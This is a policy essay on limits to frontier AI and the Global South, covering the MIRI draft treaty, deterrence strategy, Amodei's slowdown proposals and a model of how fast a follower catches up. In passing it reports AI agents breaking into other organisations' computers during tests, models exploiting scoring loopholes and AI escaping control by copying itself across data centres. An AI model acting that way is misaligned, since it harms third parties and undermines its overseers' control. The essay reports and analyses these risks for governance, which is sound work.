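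Fable had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so few people could have come to depend on it, and the direct harm was probably small. The precedent matters more, because the United States withdrew a commercial product from the citizens of every other country, including allies, with one letter and no warning. A health ministry that ran its services on such a model would have to plan for another withdrawal.

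Anthropic complained about the procedure too. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Foreign governments have more reason to complain, because even a fair American process might not give them a hearing.

*Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, an Indian Express opinion piece by a writer at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, concludes that access has become "a privilege that Washington can extend or revoke at will". It argues that a lead in AI compounds, and that India should obtain binding guarantees of access to models and computing power while it builds up its own industry. The order applied by nationality, not to every user outside the United States as the article says, so it also covered an Indian engineer working in California.

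India had been waiting for access to the most capable models even before the order. Anthropic had talked to a handful of Indian organisations about sharing an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but had not yet done so, according to the Indian Express article *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

The episode is weak evidence of ladder-kicking, because the order restricted only the use of two finished models. Other countries remained as free to build AI as before, apart from whatever a developer might have learned from those models' outputs. But the episode is strong evidence of dependence, and it gives governments another reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad. The opinion piece in The Indian Express predicts that this will pull India towards Chinese systems, and warns about security and dependence there too. A government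 that prefers open-weight models for this reason may resist safety rules for them even if it takes the danger of misuse seriously.

### Judging a limit without the means to test

Guaranteed access would not solve the problem that Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, raised at a discussion of AI governance at the United Nations in September 2026. He said that few governments can evaluate a frontier model themselves, that this will remain so for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". According to KT Press, a Rwandan news site, he described the debate as happening in two rooms. AI companies discuss safety with each other in one, and the governments competing over the technology negotiate in the other. Countries outside both rooms will still use the systems and suffer when they fail.

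Evidence about a frontier model consists largely of test results, and checking them takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. A government without these has to take someone's word for the results, so it is harder to defend a safety limit to that government by offering to show the evidence.

The June order shows how unequal states are in this respect. Anthropic says that the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. British officials therefore had some basis for judging whether the American order was reasonable, and officials in Kigali almost certainly had much less. On 23 September, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain's foreign secretary told the Security Council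 that the institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies. This cooperation gives Britain knowledge that most countries lack, but it may also make Britain's judgment less convincing to governments that distrust the United States.

A government that cannot test a model cannot tell whether a limit is a pretext, but it also cannot tell whether the model would be safe without one, so a lack of capacity is not in itself an argument against limits. Unlike Gao Wen, the Chinese adviser who put development first, Nsengiyumva accepts the aim of a slowdown and disputes who should decide on it. He called pacing the frontier "the right instinct" but objected that only a few companies and states have chosen the speed, without the world's agreement.

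One might answer that small countries already rely on foreign regulators to judge airliners and many medicines. Nsengiyumva replies that a system that works safely elsewhere may not do so with a different population and conditions. This is persuasive for everyday uses, such as a medical assistant that has to understand Kinyarwanda, but less so for the dangers that limits on frontier AI are supposed to prevent, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever it is tested. For those dangers, a country needs results from testers it trusts who are independent of the leading states, but it does not need a full laboratory of its own.

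Nsengiyumva's own proposal is consistent with this, since he offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a regional host for shared testing. At the same event, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, called for common evaluation methods. The leaders might want such help because, according to a UN scientific panel cited by KT Press, no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

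### Who alleges ladder-kicking

In the speeches that the press reported, African and Indian officials mostly asked for inclusion. They did not say that the leading states use safety as an excuse to hold them back.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned in September 2026 that AI must not create new divides. According to Outlook India, he asked other developing countries to use their existing platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", to share the tools they have developed themselves, and to keep AI "human-centric". He complained about the dismantling of multilateralism, but not about limits on frontier AI.

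Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, said that Africa must not become a continent that only consumes AI built elsewhere, but that avoiding this does not require every country to build its own frontier model. KT Press quotes him asking for enough technical and institutional capacity to make "meaningful choices" about the systems that others bring to Africa. A ceiling on frontier AI would not conflict with that request, provided that Kenya had some say in it.

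Wagner's remarks about economic imbalances include a claim about fairness, but she did not blame any particular state or safety rule. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was closer to China's position. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) says he backed a China-led initiative for cooperation on AI, though he also warned about misinformation and cyber-attacks.

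Diplomats have reasons to be polite to a country that supplies their chips and models, so their restraint does not prove that they reject the charge. But a critic cannot cite these speeches as support for the charge.

Campaigners used the harshest language. On 3 July 2026, two days after Fable came back, two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed a joint statement to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises the statement, in which the networks say that AI has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development" and that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. They also say that poorer countries supply minerals, land, energy, water and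 badly paid labour but get little power or benefit in return.

This is an accusation of exploitation rather than ladder-kicking, and Chinese companies are among the accused. The networks want the dialogue to end such extraction, make companies answer for abuses in data and AI supply chains, agree on fair rules for data, and pay for public computing power worldwide. They also want AI cooperation to follow the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. In climate diplomacy, where the principle comes from, every state has duties, but those that did most to cause the problem and are most able to act must do more. Applied to frontier AI, the principle would allow limits but require the leading states to accept the strictest ones first.

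Vashistha (2026), who leads a global AI initiative at Cornell University, likewise criticizes both powers in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. He objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. His objection concerns who takes part, so it would apply equally to a race without safety limits.

The charge itself comes from two commentators. LaForge, who writes from an American think tank, alleges that containment would have the effect of entrenching rich-world companies. The opinion piece in The Indian Express comes closer to alleging intent when it says that the country at the frontier "has every incentive to keep it scarce", though having an incentive does not establish intent. The piece is also more about chips and access to models, where restrictions already exist, than about ceilings or speed limits.

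### Four kinds of country

Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University, that the countries of the Global South do not form a group with a single interest in AI. They sort countries by their capabilities and by their aims for AI governance. They assess capabilities by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and the capacity to regulate, and aims by national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation.

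Countries that do not build frontier AI fall into four types. Most members of the African Union put development first. The members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, balance between several outside sets of rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia try to shape their own rules and technology. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work within frameworks that UNESCO or regional organisations provide.

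The same limit would affect these countries very differently. The ladder charge in List's form fits India and the Gulf states best, because they have some of the means to catch up. According to The Indian Express, India's government has assembled a shared pool of more than 34,000 AI processors and commissioned a dozen Indian models. Chip controls or a low cap on training runs could stop such a programme. These measures would change little for Fiji, which has no comparable programme, but losing access to a foreign model could hurt it badly.

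For much of Africa, the more immediate obstacle is infrastructure. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres on the continent and more than 4,400 in the United States. This is a crude measure, since they count only about 369 in China, which still builds models close to the frontier. But an African government without enough data centres and electricity may care more about the price of computing time than about limits on systems it has no plans to build.

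Cai and Guan also warn against what they call Southern romanticism, which stresses developing countries' right to speak and overlooks how much their interests differ. Like Nsengiyumva, they think representation matters less than the ability to evaluate models, regulate what the state buys and obtain computing power. They presented the report at China's main AI conference, but its conclusion does not suit anyone, including Beijing, who wants to speak for all developing countries. They list Chinese digital cooperation, along with European regulation and American technology, among the outside frameworks that put pressure on poorer states.

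They do not expect these countries to become a third force in AI governance soon. They think groups of these countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on particular matters, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. These examples do not include limits on frontier AI, although rules on chips and open-weight models would directly affect the first two.

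## The case for limits that bind every state

Governments that do not build frontier AI seldom ask for limits on it, but they have good reason to want them. If an advanced system escapes its makers' control or helps someone make a weapon, the damage may spread beyond the country that built it. People in Congo or Fiji would share the danger, despite having no say in the project and earning little from it. The case for limits that bind every state rests on this shared danger. It applies to the leading states' projects as much as anyone else's, and it does not depend on those states having good intentions.

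### Harm that crosses borders

The argument starts from the claim that some failures of advanced AI would spread across borders. Many others, such as a faulty system for paying benefits, would harm people only in the country that uses the system, and its government could deal with them alone. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that biological agents copy themselves, so a small release by someone with AI assistance could become a worldwide calamity. They also describe how an AI system outside human control might spread copies of itself across scattered data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could permanently disempower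 humanity, wherever it was built.

The builder would bear only part of this harm. The rest would fall on people outside the decision, which economists call an externality. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's people and wealth is considering a project with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do the world 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm to the world is 10 units, but the country's own share is only half a unit. If it counts only its own losses, it will go ahead for any gain above half a unit, although the world loses unless the gain exceeds 10. The country's leaders would be among the victims, so they have some reason to be careful, but less than the total harm would justify.

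Each additional developer is another source of risk. If each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster in a given year, the chance that n developers all get through the year safely is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18.2% |
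| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Each newcomer adds slightly less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, which may seem tolerable to the newcomer. But going from one developer to ten raises the chance of a disaster over ten years from about one in ten to nearly two in three.

A state that builds none of the restricted systems gains from a limit if the danger it avoids outweighs the benefits those systems would have brought it. A state that does build them can gain too, because the limit removes the risks from other states' systems as well as its own. Its best outcome would be for everyone else to stop while it carried on, so a limit needs inspections and penalties. It also needs wide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused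 together, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the example assumes

The figure of 1 per cent is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. It is also doubtful that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. If ten developers use methods that share a hidden flaw, they may all fail together or not at all, and in the extreme case ten are no more dangerous than one. On the other hand, rivals who fear one another may cut corners, so each newcomer makes the others more dangerous. The example also keeps the risk constant over time, though it might rise as systems become more capable or fall as developers learn to control them.

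The assumption that matters most to the ladder charge is that every developer is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that two leaders each have a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, because their systems are more capable, and three followers each have a 0.5 per cent chance. The combined chance of a disaster is then 7.3 per cent a year. Stopping the three followers would reduce it to 5.9 per cent, while stopping the two leaders would reduce it to 1.5 per cent. Anyone who thinks that danger grows with capability should want to limit the leaders first. The result would be different if followers were much more careless, but that claim would need evidence, and *Agreements Have a Clock* simply assumed that its follower learned about safety more slowly.

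### How strong the evidence of danger is

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody has a record of forecasting such events correctly. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10 per cent chance is far too high, since the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument is persuasive at 10 per cent and probably at 1 per cent, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten million can reasonably reject it.

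Scher and colleagues argue on technical grounds that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand, and no one can say with certainty why a trained model made a particular choice. Users still get around the safeguards on current models, and the models sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Scher and colleagues think companies that cannot fix these problems are not on course to control much more capable systems.

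The incidents of 2026 strengthen this evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies learned of some of these break-ins only afterwards. The victims had no part in the tests, so the incidents are small examples of an externality. They also show that a leading developer can fail to notice what its agents are doing in time to stop them.

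But the agents were taking tests of their hacking skill, and the developer had set up some of them wrongly. An agent that attacks a real computer in such a test may be roughly following its instructions, but in the wrong place. People did regain control, and the incidents do not establish that AI systems want power or would resist a shutdown, or how likely a worldwide catastrophe is. They also do not show that latecomers are the main danger, since the companies involved are leading American ones, although developers elsewhere may disclose less.

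### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for limits that bind every state is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from MIRI's technical governance team. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes MIRI as a research nonprofit, founded in 2000, that worked on technical safety and building up the field before turning more towards policy in 2023. The draft agreement has fifteen articles and aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

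The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report its plans in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and use only approved techniques. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A new technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

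Developers had already passed this ceiling when the drafters chose it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. They set it low partly because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After three more years at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that used to take 27 times as much compute. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they describe their numbers as best guesses.

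Existing models would be exempt, so their owners could keep running and selling them, and people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. But nobody could give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, known as post-training. How much this exemption favours the leaders depends on who owns the best models when the agreement begins.

The exemption looks riskier now than when the drafters wrote it. They noted that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, which made it fairly safe to let them run. At the Hong Kong forum in December 2026, Xue Lan said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. If he is right, people could use existing models to make the advances that the agreement is meant to stop. The agreement would then need to limit running models as well as training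 them, which the drafters say would be more invasive.

Enforcing the ceiling requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, member states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. The drafters chose this size because 16 such chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small owner could not easily cheat.

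The effect on latecomers would vary. A start-up that only adapts an existing model might never be inspected. India could keep its shared pool of AI processors, but it would need consent from both the United States and China to train even a medium-sized model.

### Who would run the agreement, and what outsiders would face

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body. The two founding members could amend the agreement by themselves. Other states could attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes, which the council would have to consider but could reject. China would help write the rules, as it has demanded since 2023, but Congo and Rwanda would get very little of what their ministers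 asked for at the United Nations.

The two founders would also have a privilege in enforcement, because only they could veto short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites. Each inspection would require the consent of both, so either could block one on its own territory. The veto would not protect them completely, because each could still spy on the other and take its own measures against a violation.

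The draft is hardest on states that refuse to join. Members would normally refuse to sell these states AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them other advanced chips. The drafters define advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. They add that members could also stop these states from renting computing power or using AI models over the internet, though the draft does not require this.

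If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It could then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips, or, as a last resort, use military force against the hardware. The draft forbids annexation and the use of these actions as a pretext for regime change. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

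Under the draft, members would also assume that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A state that never joined could therefore become a target by training a model with half the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer has already released. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. The drafters allow no state to opt out because they think a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. For a latecomer that doubts the danger, this is a far harsher restriction than the chip controls China objects to now.

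Still, the draft does not fit the usual version of the ladder charge, because a country that wanted to preserve its commercial advantage would hardly choose this method. The drafters acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. American companies would have to stop training the large models their plans depend on. The drafters would keep the ban in place until researchers had built a record over several years of solving the problems of control, which might take decades.

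The drafters concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs.

### A plan that restrains followers more than leaders

Hendrycks and colleagues also start from dangers that cross borders, but they propose a different policy. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", and competition in economic and military strength. By "rogue actors" they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

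The proposed measures are largely controls on inputs. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also report their location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Companies would guard model weights more closely and would have to let governments test their safeguards against misuse. States would agree not to release open-weight models that match expert virologists. None of these measures would limit what a leading state may build.

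In principle the controls are not directed at China, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will guard its own chips as carefully as the United States does. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and sends them illegally to China, so the line between a rogue and a rival is less clear in practice than in the definition. A small state could also ask who decides which governments are pariahs.

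Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain the leaders. They argue that if one great power tried to win total dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, so they oppose an American crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project. The threat of sabotage may restrain Washington and Beijing, but it does nothing for countries that cannot carry it out and would suffer if deterrence failed. The ladder charge fits this strategy better than it fits the MIRI draft, because latecomers would face permanent controls on what they can buy, while only the threat of sabotage would restrain the leaders. They also openly aim to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

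Hendrycks and colleagues raise a serious objection to relying on a universal halt. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that without inspections or the threat of force, each side would keep developing them in secret. But they were criticizing a voluntary moratorium. The MIRI draft, which appeared eight months later, provides for both inspections and force, though its only answer to military demand is the hope that governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they want it.

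### Arguments for limits from the Global South

Some writers from developing countries, or writing on their behalf, think these countries should care more about catastrophic risk. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) reject the idea that countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore can play only a marginal role in reducing it. All three belong to the ILINA Program, an African research group. Their paper shows why a limit might need these countries, but it assumes the risk is plausible without arguing for it, so it is not independent evidence that the danger exists.

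According to Abungu, Malonza and Adan, some latecomer states could host the supercomputers or data centres in which a foreign company trains a dangerous system. These states also supply workers who rate a model's answers so that the developer can improve it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers there could make a powerful open-weight model more dangerous. Their governments therefore have some power over AI that others build, and could use that power to refuse dangerous projects or to bargain for a share in making the rules.

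Abungu, Malonza and Adan also point to how developing countries influenced earlier international rules. Many of these countries said that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their growth, and they argued that public health should come before patents on medicines. The authors then ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. They raised this possibility almost three years before the disputes of 2026, and it is close to the position China now invites developing countries to take.

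In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a 2024 paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues make a more direct case, arguing that the most capable systems, although mostly built in rich countries, could do disproportionate harm in poorer ones. Companies might automate the work they now send abroad, which would hurt countries whose main advantage is cheap labour. AI could also make armed conflicts more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate people and weaken local cultures. The paper also warns that humans could lose control of AI, possibly leading to human extinction.

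Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues say that latecomer states may lose because the leaders keep building AI, whereas critics of limits say that latecomers lose when someone stops them from building it. Most of the harms the researchers list would not require an accident, since an AI system that works as its owner intends could still put a call centre out of business. A ceiling on frontier AI might therefore prevent some of these harms even if developers solved the problem of control.

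The economic argument from Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues could also support responses other than limits. If AI makes rich countries richer and poor countries less competitive, a government could respond by building its own AI or demanding a share of the income. Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about people in these countries to use what leverage they have over how highly capable AI develops. That could mean supporting a ceiling or bargaining over how companies use the systems.

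In the Brookings commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025), Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan present safety as a condition for lasting innovation rather than an obstacle to it. They say the risks fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. In 2022, criminals blocked computer systems at more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and demanded payment. This ransomware attack cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual output. AI could make such attacks more common.

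Another of their figures is wrong. They say cybercrime cost African nations 10 per cent of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Africa's combined output is well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be less than a quarter of 1 per cent of it.

Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that people adopt a technology when they trust it, as with M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security helped persuade people to use it. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as an example of what can happen when planners ignore local risks. They contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach, which makes safety standards part of wider programmes to build a country's skills and infrastructure. These cases support safety standards suited to each country, with people there who can enforce them. They do not show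 that a country gains from a ceiling on other countries' frontier AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues do not ask for one.

### Who should bear the cost

A shared danger does not settle who should bear the burden of avoiding it. In the table above, the yearly risk falls from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent when any five of the ten developers stop, so leaders could stop and let latecomers continue, or the other way round. Even if all ten accepted the same ceiling, a country with powerful models would still have the income from them, while a country that had planned to build its first would have none. Latecomers can therefore accept the argument about cross-border harm and still reject the terms. They can add that the leaders created most of the danger, which is the reasoning behind the climate principle that campaigners want to apply to AI.

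Defenders of a universal limit can answer that states should respond to unfair terms by bargaining over them rather than going without a limit. The danger continues while states argue about fairness, and being right about who should have borne the burden would not help a country that suffers a catastrophe. Under the MIRI draft, members would also get something in return, since they could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and council members would pay the agreement's regular budget. The draft also suggests pooling resources in the early stages, so that countries could benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. But it includes no compensation for a state that gives up plans to build, and much of the pressure to join comes from the measures it proposes against states that stay out.

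Urgency applies to the leaders too, which weakens it as a reply. A government that believes there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be willing to offer a great deal for other countries' consent, whether money, access to AI or a vote on the council. If it insists on its own terms, latecomers have reason to suspect that it cares more about its position than about the danger. A leading state might also refuse such concessions because it does not believe the warnings, which was closer to President Trump's position in 2026.

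## The case for limits that keep democracies ahead

The MIRI draft would give up the American lead in AI for the sake of safety, whereas Amodei wants to keep the lead and use it to make a slowdown feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks frontier companies to improve their models more slowly, but says they can do so without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He followed it in November with an outline for legislation.

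### The two essays

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

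He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argues that researchers can learn a lot about this from today's models, so they could put extra time to good use.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law obstructs this. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

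Amodei expects less from the third step than from the other two. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), an article in India's Business Standard, lists the agreements Amodei considers, from bans on certain dangerous uses to a global standards body and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to reach because each side would gain so much by cheating. Any deal would need strong verification, or would have to be so narrow that cheating could not give either side an existential military advantage.

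Meanwhile, he would tighten the chip controls that China objects to. He also wants companies to guard their model weights and governments to prevent what he calls unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
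3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must also pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He now describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the second essay in his newsletter thezvi, reports that Amodei backs three bills in Congress as ways to restrain China: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security.

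Amodei's argument depends on two sets of limits. The five principles would limit how fast American developers can move, and the chip and distillation measures would restrict the inputs available to China, which is behind.

### How a lead buys time

Amodei described the basic idea in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. Without a lead, the two countries would race and neither could risk the delay. He called this his best guess and admitted it might be futile.

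By September 2026 he had turned the idea into a rule. In a passage that Qian quotes, he says that democracies can slow down only as far as the lead of American companies allows, and that beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

The rule allows a delay of about six months if the working estimate of a six-month lag is right. But Amodei writes that to reduce the danger greatly, researchers would need "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the present lead. His essay on safety discusses chips and distillation at length because he wants measures on both to extend the lead until it covers the delay. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks that if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls, acted against distillation and promoted American AI infrastructure abroad, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months,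 almost exactly the extra time Amodei describes.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, also argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to put safety first. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations. They are less sure than Amodei that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

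If American companies used their whole six-month lead for safety work, they would end up level with China and would have to speed up again, find a new lead or reach an agreement. Without an agreement, the plan therefore requires controls on China with no obvious end, and Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible" does not set an end point.

He also holds that a Chinese lead would itself be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (alignment means making an AI system do what its makers intend). Even if China avoided those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

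Amodei's own evidence weakens the first reason, because the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. The second does not depend on which country is more careful. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that democracies need to defend themselves but thinks the argument skips several steps. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones, and China is strong in manufacturing. He also notes that Amodei warns of systems that might escape human control, yet assumes the same systems would obey Beijing.

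A large lead may give Washington time, but it may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### A model of catching up

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a lead lasts once the leader slows down. Capability in the model runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and compute doubles every six months.

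The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less and less as the follower catches up. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than you would expect from the size of its lead.

Gan derives a formula for the simple case in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Let *u* be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it needs

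(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

times the original lead to catch up. A follower that learns nothing from the leader closes a six-month lead in six months. If diffusion and its own research contribute equally, *u* is 1 and it needs 8.3 months. If diffusion contributes four times as much, it needs about 12.

Gan's main case assumes 12 months, a figure he took, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, that figure implies that the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. China may depend on the United States less than that. If it has a sixteenth of American compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the model's square-root rule gives it about a quarter of the leader's research capacity, nearly twice what the main case assumes. In Gan's closest alternative case, the follower catches up in about nine months.

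Gan also calculates the risk of catastrophe. He starts from a 75 per cent chance if a single leader develops AI at full speed, a figure again taken from the AI Futures Project. Many readers will find that far too high, and Gan calls his numbers a scenario and not an estimate. The comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute levels of risk. They depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes or continues until the follower finishes too.

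| Policy | First country to finish ends the danger | Follower also runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Same pause, follower's safety research as productive as the leader's | not reported | 62% |
| Same pause, follower adopts half the leader's safety progress | not reported | 47% |

The fall from 80 to 29 per cent is the best quantitative support for the claim that a lead improves safety. But it rests on the assumption that when the leader finishes first, the danger in the other country ends too, "for example through a defensive intervention". This means the leader stops or neutralises the follower's programme, which is worse for a latecomer than a temporary delay. If the leader cannot or will not intervene, the pause alone achieves little. Most of the benefit then comes from better safety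 work in the follower's country, which the leader could support by sharing its research.

Sharing safety research would fit Amodei's wider strategy, since he says other companies can adopt safety methods once a developer publishes them. Sharing would be harder when a method also makes models more capable, because publishing it would shrink the lead.

The form of the slowdown also matters. When the follower keeps racing, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the chance of global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. Making the leader's researchers work with older AI models, one form of speed limit on recursive self-improvement, raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader late, when its systems are most dangerous, and let the follower catch up. A steady limit, under which the leader devotes 5 per cent of its compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout,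 lowers the chance to 41 per cent. These figures use the more favourable assumption about how the danger ends.

### Why an agreement would have a clock

Gan also considers a pause that both countries accept. Their capabilities stay fixed, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the later a follower cheated, the faster it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as that time shrinks. In Gan's example, the required monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

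If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Cooperation becomes safer for both, so each would give up more to preserve it and has less to gain by cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the original agreement to month 31.8.

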